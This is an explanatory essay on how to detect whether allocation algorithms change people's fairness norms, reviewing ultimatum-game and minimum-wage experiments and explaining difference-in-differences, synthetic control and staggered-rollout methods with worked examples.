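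The proposers' behaviour shows why researchers shouldn't infer people's standards of fairness from their conduct alone. In the first round of the second phase, proposers who were used to keeping a large share offered less. Over the full fifteen rounds, their own past earnings had no detectable effect, and their offers followed the past experience of the responders they faced almost one for one. They had learned what responders would reject. An observer who saw only the offers might conclude that the proposers had adopted a more generous norm, when they could have been protecting their profits.

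Researchers can also study people's standards by offering them more than half the money. A responder who rejects 10% may be defending a personal claim, but self-interest cannot explain why someone would reject 90% to avoid being ahead. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an experiment in which participants responded to offers of between 10% and 90% of the money, learned about another person's preferences, and then responded to offers for themselves again. The paper concludes that people can learn from someone else an aversion to getting less than another person and to getting more. The experiment still measures behaviour, and the influence came from another person's preferences rather than from living under an allocation rule.

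### Watching and being paid

Responders in the generous market had both seen high offers and earned a lot. Herz and Taubinsky ran two more experiments to separate these influences, which brought the total to 444 participants.

In one experiment, 120 people switched roles between phases. Former proposers from the stingy market had seen low offers but had kept most of the money, so observation and earnings now had opposing influences. In the other, 174 people learned the average offer and acceptance rate in both markets after every round. They had therefore all seen the same averages, but responders had received an average of 66% of the money in the generous market and 7% in the stingy one.

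Across the three experiments, seeing offers 10 percentage points higher raised the lowest offer people would accept in the first round by 2.6 chips, while receiving a share 10 points higher raised it by 1.3. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50–75% of the original effect to the offers people saw and the rest to their own earnings. This division is approximate. The effect of earnings was statistically clear only when they combined all three experiments, and the effect of seeing offers was no longer clear after the eighth round.

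If the reference point is what changed, a simple formula describes how:

r = (1 − a − b) × ½ + a × (average share received) + b × (average share seen offered)

The first-round data give a = 0.13 and b = 0.33, which leaves a weight of 0.54 on the equal split. In the main experiment, responders from the generous market had received 62% of the money and seen offers of 57%, so the formula gives them an entitlement of about 0.54. Responders from the stingy market had received 7% and seen offers of 14%, which gives about 0.33. The table's figures of 0.61 and 0.39 come from a simpler fit that assumes the two groups moved equally far from one half. On this account, experience moved people's sense of entitlement away from an equal split, but the equal split still had the most weight.

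The large role of observation makes real deployments harder to study. People in cities that haven't adopted the food software might adapt to its deliveries just by reading about them. A comparison between cities would then understate the software's effect.

### After the minimum wage has gone

Competition set the offers in Herz and Taubinsky's markets, but an allocation system is usually a rule that somebody imposes. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) studied such a rule in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*. They divided 240 students into ten sessions, each with six "firms" and eighteen "workers". In every round, a firm could offer the same wage to up to three workers, and each worker stated in advance the lowest wage they would accept (their reservation wage). A worker who rejected an offer earned nothing in that round.

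Five sessions started with fifteen rounds without a minimum wage, followed by fifteen rounds with a minimum of 220 points. The other five reversed the order. In the sessions that introduced the minimum wage, only 9% of reservation wages were at or above 220 before the change. Afterwards, 49% were above 220, so many workers now refused a wage they would previously have accepted.

The sessions that removed the minimum wage are more relevant to drift. If the rule had no lasting influence, workers who had just lost it should have behaved like workers who had never had it. In several respects they didn't:

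| Rounds without a minimum wage | Never had one | Had just lost one |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reservation wage | 145 | 157 |
| Median reservation wage | 150 | 200 |
| Share of reservation wages at 200 or more | 28% | 52% |
| Share of reservation wages below 30 | 10% | 17% |
| Mean wage paid | 188 | 213 |

The difference in medians was statistically significant when Falk and colleagues calculated a median for each session and round, but the difference in means was not. The last rows show why the results differ. Both very high and very low demands became more common after removal, and the low ones held down the mean. A drift study that reported only the mean could therefore miss a change in how much people disagree.

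The order of the phases also complicates the comparison. Workers who had lost the minimum wage were in rounds 16 to 30, while workers who had never had one were in rounds 1 to 15. No group played all thirty rounds without a minimum wage, so practice at the game could account for some of the difference. Herz and Taubinsky also object that the money available to a firm and a worker depended on how many other workers accepted. A reservation wage could therefore reflect a guess about other people's decisions as well as a view of fairness.

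Falk and colleagues also ran two sessions in which the 220 points were only a guideline that firms could ignore. The average reservation wage rose from 115 before the announcement to 154 after it, although almost nobody demanded more than 220. These sessions had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from practice. Still, it suggests that a system that only recommends allocations could influence what people will accept. Outside the laboratory, Fedorets and Shupe found in *Great expectations* that minimum wage laws raised low-wage workers' reservation wages only temporarily.

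The change observed in these sessions was again in behaviour. Falk and colleagues infer that workers' views of a fair wage had changed, and suggest that people who get used to a high wage come to regard it as a right. But workers might also have judged the same wage differently because they saw a different intention behind it. An offer of 220 seems generous when the firm makes it voluntarily, but not when the law requires it. Falk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a proposer could offer $2 out of $10. Responders rejected this offer 44% of the time when the proposer could have chosen an equal split, but 9% of the time when the only alternative was to keep everything. Nothing suggests that the responders' standards differed between the two cases.

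Intentions can't easily explain why demands stayed high after the minimum wage was removed, because firms were then free to choose again. But they complicate any comparison between a program and a person. If residents accept a decision from the food software that they would have resented from a dispatcher, it may simply be because they don't think the software intended anything by it.

### Unfairness from an AI

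Evidence on whether people tolerate more unfairness from machines is mixed. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports that most earlier ultimatum-game studies found people more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI or computer than from a human, but at least one found the opposite. The paper's first experiment, with 213 participants analysed, found no significant difference in how people treated the two kinds of partner. The difference was close to significant in one analysis (p = 0.051) but not in another (p = 0.18).

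In four experiments with 2,425 participants in total, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (*AI-Induced Indifference*, 2025) compared people who had received an unfair allocation from an AI with people who had received one from a human. Those the AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish an unfair human at their own expense in a later, unrelated decision. Participants also blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfairness, which may explain the result.

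This is a change in how people behave towards third parties, so it is more worrying than a change in what they accept for themselves. But it doesn't show that participants had come to see unfair divisions as fair. Comparing an unfair AI with an unfair human also doesn't show whether the AI made people more indifferent or the human made them angrier and readier to punish. Adding a group that had not previously been treated unfairly would show how much each contributed.

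Other experiments track people's ratings of a system's fairness while they interact with it. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied 40 people and varied whether a robot acted unfairly early or late in an interaction. Fairness ratings changed during the interaction and depended on when the robot acted unfairly. A single rating at the end would not have captured the change. The study shows that perceived fairness can change within minutes, but people could have applied the same standard throughout and changed their ratings because the robot's behavior changed.

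Fairness ratings can also change without a matching change in behaviour. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people faced repeated decisions by a model. Participants could stop dealing with the model or invest in improving their chances of a favourable decision. Bias in the model did not detectably change their willingness to do either, even though they rated it as less fair when it was biased against their own group. If the food network counted only how many charities stayed in the scheme, it could mistake continued participation for approval.

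### Answering when an AI is learning

People also behave differently when they know their choices will become training data. In their first experiment in 2023, Treiman and colleagues told 110 people that their decisions in the ultimatum game would train an AI, which they would encounter in a later session. Another 103 people played without being told this. Everyone responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. The first group also saw a webcam icon on the screen as a reminder that they were training the AI.

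The people training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), while the groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6 (p = 0.58). In a second experiment, participants training an AI that only other people would face also became more likely to reject unfair offers, which suggests that trainers were not acting only to get better offers for themselves in the later session.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. After the first session, participants could return to play again, knowing that this time nobody would use their choices for training. Those who had previously trained an AI still behaved differently, and the researchers conclude that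 the new behaviour had become a habit.

If so, the change is lasting, but it is not necessarily a change in standards. People may form a habit of rejecting $3 without raising their idea of a fair share. Having them act as impartial spectators would test their standard better, because a habit of refusing offers would not apply there. Participants also chose whether to return, so the groups in the later session may have differed in ways that the original lottery had ruled out.

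The follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tested whether people deliberate when they train an AI. In its three experiments, the AI was learning how to respond to offers that participants would make later. Participants could have maximised their earnings by accepting low offers, which would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Instead, they rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign that they relied on intuition. That interpretation assumes that deliberation would have led people to maximise their earnings, but someone who had thought carefully and decided that an AI ought to insist on fair treatment would also have rejected the offers.

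These participants became stricter about unfairness because they believed their answers would teach a machine, not because they were adapting to an AI's allocations. This matters for any allocation system built from people's judgments. Suppose the food network tells residents before launch that their answers will set the software's weights, then describes later surveys as ordinary research. If residents respond as these participants did, their answers could become more lenient after launch even though their standard has stayed the same. The network would need to give the same explanation every time, and even then a habit from the first survey could carry over into the next.

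### Years, stakes and neighbours

Herz and Taubinsky's sessions lasted about 75 minutes and Falk and colleagues' about two hours, whereas residents might live under an allocation system for ten years. In that time, small changes could accumulate, or people could return to their earlier views once the novelty wore off. The fading in Herz and Taubinsky's second phase began after the original markets had closed, so it does not settle which would happen. It is better evidence of how quickly people might recover after a system is removed than of how far they would adapt while it stayed in place.

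The stakes were also small. Participants in the two economics experiments earned about $40 on average. In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, the bonus was 5% of the amount earned in one randomly selected round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost a participant at most 15 cents. Falk and colleagues point to experiments in which fairness still affected behaviour with up to three months' income at stake, and to representative samples in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland that behaved much like students. Those findings suggest that concern for fairness isn't limited to students or small sums, but they don't establish that an hour's experience would change what someone considers fair when the good is a kidney or a week's food.

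A fairness norm also depends on what people expect of one another, and these experiments excluded most of that influence. Participants played anonymously with changing partners, and Falk and colleagues' workers did not know what other firms paid. Falk and colleagues note that in a real workplace, comparisons with co-workers might matter even more than comparisons with the employer. Residents of a city can complain to each other about a delivery, hear that their neighbours think it was reasonable, and revise their expectations. Such conversations might protect an old norm, because people disapprove of anyone who abandons it, or might speed its decline once enough people have changed their minds. To find out which happens, researchers have to follow whole communities for years, including some that never had the system.

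## Repeated surveys with unexposed comparison populations

Researchers can't observe how fairness norms in a city would have changed without its allocation software, but they can survey similar cities that don't use it. They need at least one survey wave before the launch and one after it, both in places that adopt the system (exposed sites) and in similar places that never adopt it or adopt it later (comparison sites).

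A brief search of preprints and the wider web found no study that used repeated surveys and an unexposed comparison population to test whether an algorithm changed fairness norms. One may exist, but most published work seems to address other questions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, classifies studies by whether they examine an algorithm's design, differences between individuals, the consequences of perceived fairness, or comparisons with human decision-makers. None of these categories covers changes in people's standards over time. In 2024, Claure, Candon and colleagues believed they were the first to track fairness perceptions during an interaction with a robot. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, participants only imagined the deployment.

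*Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, a study of pensions in China, has the closest design that the search found. It compares 8 provinces in a central government pilot with 12 provinces outside it, using surveys of over 5,000 residents from 2004 and 2009, before and after the pilot began. The government was promoting the idea that individuals share responsibility for their pensions. The pilot made residents more likely to accept this idea, and longer exposure strengthened the change. This is fairly close to evidence of drift in a fairness norm, because paying for old age is a burden that people have to share. But the pilot came with the government's arguments for it, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hearing those arguments from the effect of living under the policy.

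### Subtracting the other cities' change

Suppose the food network's survey also asks whether a charity's distance should count as much as its need, which is how the software weighs them. The percentages who agree, one year before the launch and two years after it, are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed cities | 52 | 61 | +9 |
| Comparison cities | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Difference | 2 | 6 | +4 |

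Based on a before-and-after survey of the exposed cities alone, the software's estimated effect would be 9 points. The difference-in-differences estimate is the change at exposed sites minus the change at comparison sites, or 9 − 5 = 4 points.

The 9-point change in the exposed cities is the deployment effect plus the change that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the comparison cities' change from both sides gives

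estimate = deployment effect + (change that would have happened anyway − change in comparison cities)

The part in brackets is the error. It is zero if, without the software, the exposed cities would have changed by the same amount as the comparison cities did. This is the parallel trends assumption. In the example, it means agreement in the exposed cities would have risen from 52% to 57% without the software. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, because the initial 2-point gap cancels out.

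The estimate applies only to the cities that adopted the software, and other cities might have reacted differently. The first survey must also come before people start reacting to the launch. If advance publicity had already raised agreement in the exposed cities from 50% to 52%, the software's full effect would be 6 points, and the estimate would be 2 points too low.

### What earlier waves can show

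Nobody can test parallel trends directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups were changing together before the launch. Suppose the last three yearly surveys before launch recorded 48%, 50% and 52% in the exposed cities and 48%, 49% and 50% in the comparison cities. The gap was already growing by a point a year. The two surveys used in the estimate are three years apart, so if that trend had continued, 3 of the estimated 4 points would have appeared without the software.

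If the populations' answers had moved together in earlier waves, the assumption would be more plausible but still not certain. A new mayor might win an election by campaigning against wasteful driving, then introduce the software as part of the same effort. The campaign itself could change people's views, and this effect would not show up in surveys taken before it.

Checks of earlier trends also miss small differences. If residents waver on this question as much as participants did on the hard kidney choices, wavering alone can make the changes in two groups of 1,000 people differ by up to about 4 points (the gap will be smaller in 19 cases out of 20). A real divergence of a point a year could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that earlier trends were parallel.

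*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent methods, describes several responses to this uncertainty. Researchers can assume parallel trends only among residents with similar measured characteristics, such as age and income. They can also calculate how far the trends would have to diverge to overturn their conclusion. In the food example, if the groups would have diverged by at most 1 point a year in either direction, the effect is between 1 and 7 points, before allowing for sampling error. If they could have diverged by more than about 1.3 points a year, the range includes zero. Sceptics and supporters of the software can then debate whether a divergence that large is realistic.

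### Percentage points or odds

The estimated effect can also depend on how researchers measure change. Suppose agreement rises from 50% to 60% in the exposed cities and from 80% to 88% in the comparison cities. In percentage points, the estimate is 10 − 8 = +2, so the software seems to have increased agreement.

Statisticians often use odds instead, meaning the number of people who agree for each person who doesn't. In the exposed cities the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, and in the comparison cities they rise from 4 to about 7.3. Taking logarithms, so that multiplying the odds by a given factor always counts as the same change, gives

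log(1.5/1) − log(7.33/4) = 0.41 − 0.61 = −0.20

When changes are compared in log odds, the software seems to have reduced agreement. The log-odds and percentage-point calculations are both correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the software. The exposed cities actually reached 60%. Without the software, they would have reached 58% if trends had been parallel in percentage points, or about 65% if trends had been parallel in log odds.

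There is a case for each. Percentage points give every additional person who agrees the same weight. But only 20% of residents in the comparison cities initially disagreed, and agreement grew by an amount equivalent to two-fifths of that group, compared with one-fifth in the exposed cities. If the background change was a steady process of persuasion, it was arguably stronger in the comparison cities.

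The best protection is to choose comparison sites where agreement starts near the same level as at the exposed sites. In the original example, where agreement started at 52% and 50%, the estimate in log odds is +0.17, which has the same sign as the estimate of 4 percentage points.

Ratings from 0 to 100 raise a similar problem, because the step from 50 to 60 may not mean the same as the step from 80 to 90. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that parallel trends holds under every rescaling that keeps the answers in order if, and only if, the share of residents at or below each cut-off on the scale would change by the same amount in both groups. Randomly choosing which cities get the software would make this condition plausible, but *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* warns that it probably fails in most settings where researchers use the method.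 Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and check whether another reasonable scale would reverse them.

### Choosing the comparison cities

Food networks don't adopt software at random. The directors might start with cities where residents had been complaining about long drives. If residents there were already giving more weight to distance, that change would have led to the software's adoption, and the estimate of the software's effect would be too high. The estimate can also be too low. A scandal about spoiled food might make residents care about distance for a year and prompt the city to adopt the software. As the scandal faded, agreement would fall back, and the software would appear to have reduced it.

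Researchers therefore need to find out why each city adopted the system. The best comparison cities are those that also wanted it but did not get it for reasons unrelated to residents' opinions, such as a supplier delay. Some may get it later, and adoption on different dates complicates the analysis. The comparison cities should resemble the exposed cities in food prices, number of charities and opinions before the launch. Matching them on something the software could change, such as the number of charities served two years later, might remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

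Sometimes no single city is a good match. The synthetic control method, which the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, combines several unexposed cities into a weighted average that follows the exposed city's earlier path. Here is an invented case with two such cities, each given a weight of one half:

| | Three waves before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed city | 46, 49, 52 | 61 |
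| City B | 40, 45, 50 | 54 |
| City C | 52, 53, 54 | 58 |
| Average of B and C | 46, 49, 52 | 56 |

Before the launch, City B was changing faster than the exposed city and City C more slowly, but their average matches it exactly. The estimated effect is 61 − 56 = 5 points. Three waves are too few to give much confidence in this match, especially in opinion surveys, because the weights may be fitting random fluctuations. Researchers can check this by applying the same procedure to cities that never adopted the software. If it often produces gaps of 5 points there too, the estimate is weak evidence of an effect.

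Even well-chosen comparison cities may become exposed, because residents can read about the software. If news coverage caused 2 points of the 5-point rise in agreement in the comparison cities, the software's true effect in the exposed cities would be 6 points rather than 4. Using comparison cities with separate local media would reduce this problem, but those cities may be less similar to the exposed cities in other ways.

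A national event may expose everyone, leaving no comparison population. Wei, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in Public Trust, Perceived Societal Fairness, and Well-Being*, compared answers from 15,487 Chinese residents in 2018 and 2020, before and after COVID-19 began. Because the pandemic affected everyone, the comparison cannot separate its effect on perceived fairness from the effects of anything else that changed in those two years. A food program launched nationwide on one day would create the same problem.

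People also move between cities, which dilutes the measured effect. If a tenth of the residents surveyed in each group had spent the two years in the other kind of city, a true effect of 5 points would appear as 4. Recording where people lived before the launch lets researchers identify the movers and keep them in their original group. This prevents people from changing groups because of their views, but it doesn't remove the dilution.

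Other AI systems will be in use in both kinds of city. If those systems change norms equally in both, the subtraction removes their influence, and the estimate covers only what the food software adds. An estimate of zero would not show that algorithms have no effect on fairness norms, because residents might already have adapted to algorithmic decisions about loans or jobs, leaving little for the food software to change.

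China's social credit systems, which reward and penalise people according to assessments of their trustworthiness, illustrate how far official exposure can differ from what people experience. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that over 80% of survey respondents used a commercial system. Although 43% of respondents lived in areas with local government pilots, only 11% of that group knew they were part of one. Of all respondents, 7% believed they were in a government pilot. These figures imply that about a third of the people who believed this lived somewhere without a known pilot. A comparison between pilot areas and other areas would mostly involve people who used commercial systems and were unaware of any government one.

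The media can also influence both groups. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that almost 80% of Chinese citizens support social credit in opinion surveys, and describes work on whether information control contributes to that support. If it does, national media could raise approval in cities with and without pilots, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

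When nobody is unexposed, researchers can compare degrees of exposure, as the Chinese pension study did with time under the pilot. For the food software, they could use years since launch or the number of deliveries in a neighbourhood. This requires a broader version of the parallel trends assumption, that people with high and low exposure would have changed equally without the software. The people who receive the most deliveries are probably poorer than their neighbours, so a rise in food prices could change their views more. Awareness of the software is an even riskier measure, because people who already care about food allocation are more likely to have read about it.

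### The same people or new ones

Researchers can interview the same people in every wave (a panel) or draw a fresh sample each time. A panel shows whether individuals changed their answers, and it usually measures change more precisely because stable differences between people cancel out. Fresh samples represent the current population better, but their averages also change when the makeup of the population changes.

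Answering earlier surveys can also change how panel members answer later ones, an effect known as panel conditioning. Difference-in-differences removes this effect if it is the same in both kinds of city, but it may be stronger in the exposed cities, where there is a new system to notice. Adding a fresh sample to each wave helps to detect such a difference. For example, agreement in the exposed cities might rise by 9 points in the panel and 6 in the fresh samples, while both rise by 5 in the comparison cities. The panel would then give an estimate of 4 points and the fresh samples an estimate of 1.

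Dropout could produce the same discrepancy. Suppose a panel in the exposed cities starts with 1,000 people, of whom 520 think distance should count as much as need. Nobody changes their mind, but a quarter of the 480 who disagree are so annoyed by the software that they stop answering surveys about it. In the next wave, 520 of the remaining 880 people agree, or 59%, so agreement appears to have risen by 7 points.

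Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated a similar process with a bank and loan applicants from two demographic groups. Each applicant could see the results of ten acquaintances, eight of them from the applicant's own group. Rejected applicants perceived the decision as unfair and left for good if they could have repaid and the bank had also rejected them in the previous round, or if the bank had rejected a larger share of their acquaintances from their own group than from the other. Applicants whom the bank correctly rejected as unable to repay also left.

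When the bank tried only to predict repayment accurately, the share of applicants remaining after one round differed by 26.6 percentage points between the groups. By the fifth round, only 15% of all applicants remained. Measured unfairness was lower than in a version of the simulation where nobody could leave, because many of the disadvantaged applicants had left and were no longer counted. Dankloff and colleagues call this survivorship bias.

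In the simulation, people leave when they perceive unfairness because the researchers wrote that rule into it. Real people may behave differently, and Gemalmaz and Yin's experiments found no clear sign that people leave for this reason. A survey about the food software should still sample residents generally, since a survey of participating charities would miss any that had left in protest.

Comparing the first-wave answers of people who stayed with those of people who left will reveal the dropout in the panel of 1,000. Limiting both waves to the 880 who stayed would also give the right answer there, since 59% of them agreed both times. It would not work if people left because their views had changed after the first wave. Researchers would then have to track down some of those who left, or calculate how much the result would change under different assumptions about their views.

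### East and West Germans

In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the division and reunification of Germany to study how an economic system affects people's views. The Allies set the border after the Second World War based on bargaining and the positions of their armies, without regard to what Germans thought about the welfare state. East Germans then lived under Communism until 1990, when West Germany's political and economic system replaced it.

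The 2006 manuscript of the article uses data from the German Socio-Economic Panel. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said who should be responsible for people's financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, for families, and for people needing care. The five possible answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". The researchers counted the two most pro-state answers as support for the state, and found similar results when they used all five answers. They classified people as East or West German by where they had lived before reunification, even if they had since moved. Each question had about 11,400 answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, with people who answered in both years counted twice.

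In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to support the state's role than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs, education and families. By 2002, the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept narrowing at that rate. In 2017, when the panel survey included the question again, East Germans were still more supportive of the state's role, and convergence had slowed considerably.

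The 1997 gap is a simple difference between two groups, since no comparable survey from before the division exists. The narrowing between 1997 and 2002 is a difference-in-differences estimate that compares East Germans, who were gaining experience of the Western system, with West Germans. West Germans became more supportive of the state on three of the five questions, so a study of East Germans alone would have missed part of the convergence. But East Germans had already lived under the Western system for seven years by the first wave, and no earlier wave shows how the two groups' views had been changing.

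The researchers also separated changes in individuals' views from changes in the makeup of the population. Among people who answered in both years, the gap narrowed by about a third less on average than in the full sample. They concluded that two-thirds of the convergence came from people changing their views and one-third from younger people replacing older ones. This division is approximate because limiting the sample to people who answered twice removed about 24% of the observations, including those from people who had simply stopped responding, whose views may have been changing differently.

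Older East Germans, most of whom had lived under Communism longer, differed more from West Germans of the same age. The gap was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. This supports the idea that longer exposure has a larger effect, although on some questions support for the state was highest among East Germans born between 1931 and 1945.

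Migration is a more serious difficulty. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. If people who disliked state control were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have supported the state more even if Communism had changed nobody's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that selection alone would have produced a stable gap, but individuals' views converged after reunification. The convergence is good evidence that selection wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much of the 1997 gap was due to selection. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann have since argued that East and West also differed before the division.

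Economic interests also explain some of the gap. Eastern states received more public money, and adjusting for these transfers reduced the estimated difference by about a quarter on average.

The study is relevant to allocation systems because it measured views on who *should* be responsible, which is closer to a fairness standard than approval of a particular government is. It did not measure what people expected their neighbours to think. East Germany controlled schools, newspapers and television, and shaped almost every part of economic life for decades. Food-allocation software is a tiny intervention by comparison, so the size of the German gap is weak evidence of how much drift to expect from it. But because the gap persisted, a city that abandoned similar software a few years ago may be a poor comparison site.

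### Land titles in Buenos Aires

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2007), in *The Formation of Beliefs*, studied a smaller change that came much closer to random assignment. In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, believing that the state owned it, but it belonged to thirteen private owners. In 1984, the provincial congress passed a law to compensate the owners and give the land to the families. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and five went to court. Whether a family could get a legal title therefore depended on whose land it had happened to settle on.

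*Property Rights and Beliefs*, the 2004 draft of the article, reports a survey from early 2003 and focuses on 313 households that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. There was no survey before the families received titles, so the study relies on the two groups having been alike at the start rather than on a difference-in-differences comparison. Earlier research had found the groups similar in characteristics such as age, education and distance from a nearby creek, though families without an offer had slightly larger plots.

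Some families on land the state had acquired did not get titles, for example because they had missed a registration step. Those families might have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their beliefs. The researchers therefore used the original owner's decision, rather than which families completed the process, to estimate the effect of a title. If some cities declined the food software, a study could similarly compare cities by whether the network offered it to them.

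The survey asked about four beliefs, and a polling firm put the same questions to residents of greater Buenos Aires:

| Share who agreed | No title | Title | Buenos Aires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed alone | 32.2% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Money is important for happiness | 48.7% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Other people can be trusted | 29.5% | 41.3% | 47.6% |
| People who make an effort do better | 73.7% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

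Families with titles gave more pro-market answers to the first three questions, but the difference on the effort question was not statistically clear. In the published article, an index of market beliefs is 20% higher for families with titles.

These questions mostly concern how the world works. The draft also reports answers to questions about values, including one directly about fairness. Respondents imagined two bricklayers of the same age, one more efficient and one with a larger family to support, and said whether it was fair to pay the efficient one more. Having a title made almost no difference (1.2 percentage points, standard error 6.4). It also didn't clearly change views on whether a family may occupy land that its owner isn't using, a subject these respondents knew from direct experience.

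Di Tella and colleagues conclude in the draft that titles changed beliefs but not values. The bricklayer question alone can't establish this, because its result is consistent with anything from an 11-point fall to a 14-point rise, a range that includes a change as large as the roughly 12-point difference between the groups on whether a person can succeed alone. The combined results are stronger evidence, since titles raised a four-point index of pro-market beliefs by 0.53 (standard error 0.13) but changed a similar index of values by −0.01 (standard error 0.14). Values therefore probably didn't change as much as beliefs did. For the food software, this is a reason to ask separately whether long drives spoil food and how much distance *should* count, since residents could change one answer without changing the other.

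Comparing families with and without titles also differs from comparing cities with and without an algorithm, because both groups of families lived under the same law and only one received something valuable from it. It is closer to comparing charities that received deliveries with charities in the same city that didn't, which would measure the effect of a favourable decision, as Wang and colleagues' pass-or-fail experiment did. The families also lived close together and could talk to one another. If families without titles had picked up a new standard of fairness from neighbours with titles, the two groups would have given the same answers and the survey would have shown no effect.

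## Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences analysis

The food network introduces its software in some cities earlier than in others, as many organisations do when they lack the staff to convert every site at once. This staggered rollout helps researchers because each city can serve as a comparison until it gets the software. A waiting city has already agreed to take the software, so it probably resembles the early cities more than a city that refused would. Having several launches also helps rule out other causes. A jump in food prices might explain a change in the first city, but an outside cause could explain the same change in every city only if it recurred just after each launch.

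The usual way of combining these comparisons can fail badly when the effect grows over time. This matters for detecting drift because people probably take months or years to adopt a new standard of fairness.

### A real effect that comes out as zero

Researchers often analyse staggered rollouts with a two-way regression:

answer in city i at wave t = αᵢ + γₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + error

Here αᵢ is a fixed level for each city, and γₜ is a change that all cities share at each wave. Dᵢₜ is 1 if city i is using the software at wave t and 0 otherwise, so β is meant to be the software's effect. If there are only two waves and some cities launch the software between them, β equals the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that β is generally reliable in that case even if the effect varies, but not when there are several periods and different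 launch dates.

Suppose there are two cities and three yearly waves. City A launches the software before the second wave and City B before the third. In both cities, the software raises agreement that distance should count as much as need by 2 points in the first year of use and by 6 points in the second (6 in total, not 6 more). Nothing else changes, and both cities start from a level labelled 0:

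| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 2 (in use) | 6 (in use) |
| City B | 0 | 0 | 2 (in use) |

The effects while the software is in use are 2, 6 and 2 points, which average 3.3, but the regression gives a β of exactly 0.

With these launch dates, β is the average of two simple comparisons. One compares A with B between the first two waves, when only A launches:

(2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2

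The other compares B with A between the last two waves, when only B launches:

(2 − 0) − (6 − 2) = 2 − 4 = −2

The average of 2 and −2 is 0. The first comparison is sound, but the second uses A as the comparison city while the software is still changing opinion there, so it subtracts 4 points that the software caused in A. If the effect in A had stayed at 2 points, A would not have changed between the last two waves, and the second comparison would also have given the right answer.

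The same calculation, written in terms of the three true effects, is

β = (A's effect in wave 2) − ½ × (A's effect in wave 3) + ½ × (B's effect in wave 3) = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0

The effect in A in wave 3 has a negative weight, so the larger it is, the lower β becomes. If it had been 10 points instead of 6, β would be −2. The researchers would then report that the software had reduced agreement, even though it had raised agreement in both cities at every wave after launch.

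A researcher might not notice anything wrong, because the fitted regression is a plausible description of the data. It implies that A is always 2 points above B, and that agreement in both cities rises by 1 point and then by 3 for reasons unrelated to the software. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) describes the general problem. The city and wave terms absorb part of the effect, and a city's term absorbs more the longer the city has been exposed.

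Differences in the effect between cities don't cause the negative weights by themselves. If the effect were always 4 points in A and always 2 in B, β would be 3, which is a reasonable summary. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of this research, reports that β is a proper weighted average in staggered rollouts if effects vary between groups but not over time. It adds that constant effects over time are often implausible. They would be especially so for a norm, because the whole change in residents' views would have to happen on launch day.

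### Comparing only with cities that are still waiting

*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) proves that the two-way coefficient is a weighted average of all possible comparisons between two groups before and after one of them adopts. His earlier guide for researchers, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), points out that every site is a control in some of these comparisons, including sites that have already adopted. Listing the comparisons and their weights shows how much of an estimate depends on using sites that have already adopted as controls.

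Suppose a third city, C, never adopts the software and stays at 0. The regression now combines four comparisons:

| Comparison | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A with C | 4 | 1/3 |
| B with C | 2 | 1/3 |
| A with B, before B launches | 2 | 1/6 |
| B with A, after A launches | −2 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 2 points. Adding an unexposed city improved the estimate, but it is still well below 3.3. The last row of the decomposition shows that a sixth of the weight is on the faulty comparison, but the decomposition does not correct for this. The weights also depend on the size of the groups and the timing of the launches rather than on how much each comparison matters to the food network.

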